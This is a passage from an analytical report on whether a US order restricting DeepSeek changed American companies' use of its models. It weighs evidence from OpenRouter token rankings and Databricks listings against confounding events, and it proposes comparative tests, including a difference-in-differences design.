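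Databricks, an American company that runs data and AI services for businesses, publishes an index of the models its corporate customers use. The 2 November edition listed DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and still counted DeepSeek among the open-weight models that Databricks hosts. This suggests that Databricks had not dropped DeepSeek two weeks after the news. It is weaker evidence about customers, since a model can stay on a list of past use while people are leaving it.

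OpenRouter also continued to offer DeepSeek. The sources discussed here do not show whether Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose clouds are much larger, added or removed a DeepSeek model after 19 October. They also do not give download numbers from before and after that date. A change in a big cloud's catalogue would be better evidence than downloads, because it could affect thousands of customers at once.

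After 19 October, no company named in these sources announced that it was leaving DeepSeek because of the order, or that it had considered leaving and decided to stay. Lindy, a start-up, had switched to DeepSeek V4 in June and saved millions of dollars. On 2 November, Li cited it as an example of what American companies stood to lose, but did not report any change in its plans. When the House report came out, Smalley asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for comment, and none responded immediately.

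This silence is weak evidence either way. A company has no reason to announce that it used to rely on a banned product, or to invite a letter from Congress by saying that it still does. A vendor that advertised dropping DeepSeek would probably be one that hoped to sell to the government.

### What else changed in the same weeks

DeepSeek had an unusually bad week just before 19 October, which complicates a simple before-and-after comparison. On 15 October its main models were unavailable through its API for nearly five hours, according to DoNews, and V4.1 Flash's weekly use fell by about 8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then refunded everything its users had spent from 8 to 14 October. Some of the growth in the following week was probably a recovery, although DeepSeek's share was still well above its level in the week to 11 October.

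The update of 17 October mattered more. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* explains that it improved V4.1 Flash's coding at no extra charge and that developers could use it without changing their code. A better model at the same price would normally gain users. It might have gained even more without the order, but weekly rankings cannot show that.

Price changes can have large effects on use within days. When MiniMax began charging for its new M3.1 Flash, which had been free at first, the model's weekly use fell 55%, from 13.7 trillion tokens to 6.23 trillion. Anthropic had also recently cut the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which may have helped American models in October. Effects of this size would easily mask a 5% or 10% change in use caused by the order.

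New models came out throughout the period. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro within days of the news and published its weights on 4 November, the same day Tencent released the full version of its Hy4 model. Four models entered OpenRouter's top 20 in the week to 8 November, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜*. Tencent released the cheaper Hy4 flash on 16 November, and within two weeks it was second only to DeepSeek.

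American alternatives were also improving. Reflection AI released Beam in early October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Ergo came too late to affect the November figures, but it will complicate any comparison that continues into the winter. Apart from the DeepSeek order, the House report of 20 November and Beijing's proposed export controls gave companies two more reasons to reconsider Chinese models.

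Developers often change models even without a ban. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, which presumably means a typical model loses half its use in that time. The OpenRouter data end almost exactly six weeks after 19 October, so a company that stopped using a particular DeepSeek model in that period may have done so as part of this normal turnover.

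### How to test for an effect

The most useful comparison would be between DeepSeek's American and foreign customers. An outage, a price cut or a better model affects both groups, but the order should mainly affect the Americans. If DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from 20% to 30% among foreign companies and from 20% to 24% among American ones, its American share would have grown but would still be six points lower than if it had followed the foreign trend.

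GuruFocus published a figure for American companies in July, so OpenRouter's data probably allow the same calculation for the weeks before and after 19 October, with DeepSeek separated from the other Chinese developers. The results would be more informative than any of the worldwide totals, but they would still miss companies that run the weights themselves.

A second test would compare software vendors that have civilian federal customers with similar vendors that have none. The estimated effect of the order is

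(*F* after − *F* before) − (*N* after − *N* before)

where *F* is the share of vendors with federal customers that use DeepSeek, and *N* is the share among the others. Suppose *F* fell from 30% to 27% while *N* rose from 30% to 36%. The estimate would be a loss of nine percentage points, three times what the federal vendors' figures show on their own.

Federal contracts are public, so a researcher could sort the vendors fairly easily. Finding out which models they use is harder. Many vendors publish lists of the outside companies that handle their customers' data, and web archives keep dated copies. A vendor that calls DeepSeek's API would list DeepSeek, but one that runs the weights on a rented server might list only the server's owner, so a confidential survey would probably be necessary.

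The number of vendors could also be a problem. If about 20% of them use DeepSeek, a one-time survey would need roughly 900 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. Following the same companies over time would reduce that number. But if most vendors with federal customers avoided DeepSeek after the 2025 restrictions, too few may be left to study.

This test is also a poor way to check the experts' most ambitious claim, that the order made the whole market more cautious. If the order frightened vendors without federal customers, *N* would fall as well, and the formula would subtract part of the effect it was meant to measure. The test is good for checking whether vendors dropped DeepSeek to protect government sales, but the comparison with foreign customers is a better test of market-wide caution.

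To find out whether companies became wary of all Chinese models, a researcher would need to track Qwen and Kimi in the same way. If American companies moved away from DeepSeek but their use of the other two did not fall, they were probably switching suppliers to comply with the order or avoid trouble. If all three lost more share to American open models in the United States than abroad, a general fear of Chinese models would be a more likely explanation.

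The worldwide rankings allow only a crude version of this comparison. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash, which was available before the order, processed 12.2 trillion tokens in the week to 18 October and 12 trillion in the last week of November, while usage of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash tripled. A rush from DeepSeek to Zhipu would have raised GLM's usage and lowered V4.1 Flash's. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor comparison because it came out just after the news, so its growth is measured from almost nothing. Qwen was not among the ten most-used models in late November.

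Researchers should compare spending as well as tokens. In the week to 22 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro accounted for 10.1% of OpenRouter customers' spending on coding, and DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash for only 5.2%, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* ("Chinese models first for 30 straight weeks"). DeepSeek had processed many times more tokens than Kimi. A company that moved its most difficult programming from DeepSeek to Kimi might therefore barely affect the token rankings but visibly change the spending figures.

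The test would need to start before October, because agencies had the order from the summer and some may have told their vendors then. A drop in August among vendors with federal customers could therefore be an early effect. The test would also need to run past November, because contracting officers may take six months to add the order to a contract. It should count companies starting new projects separately, since any wariness should appear there first.
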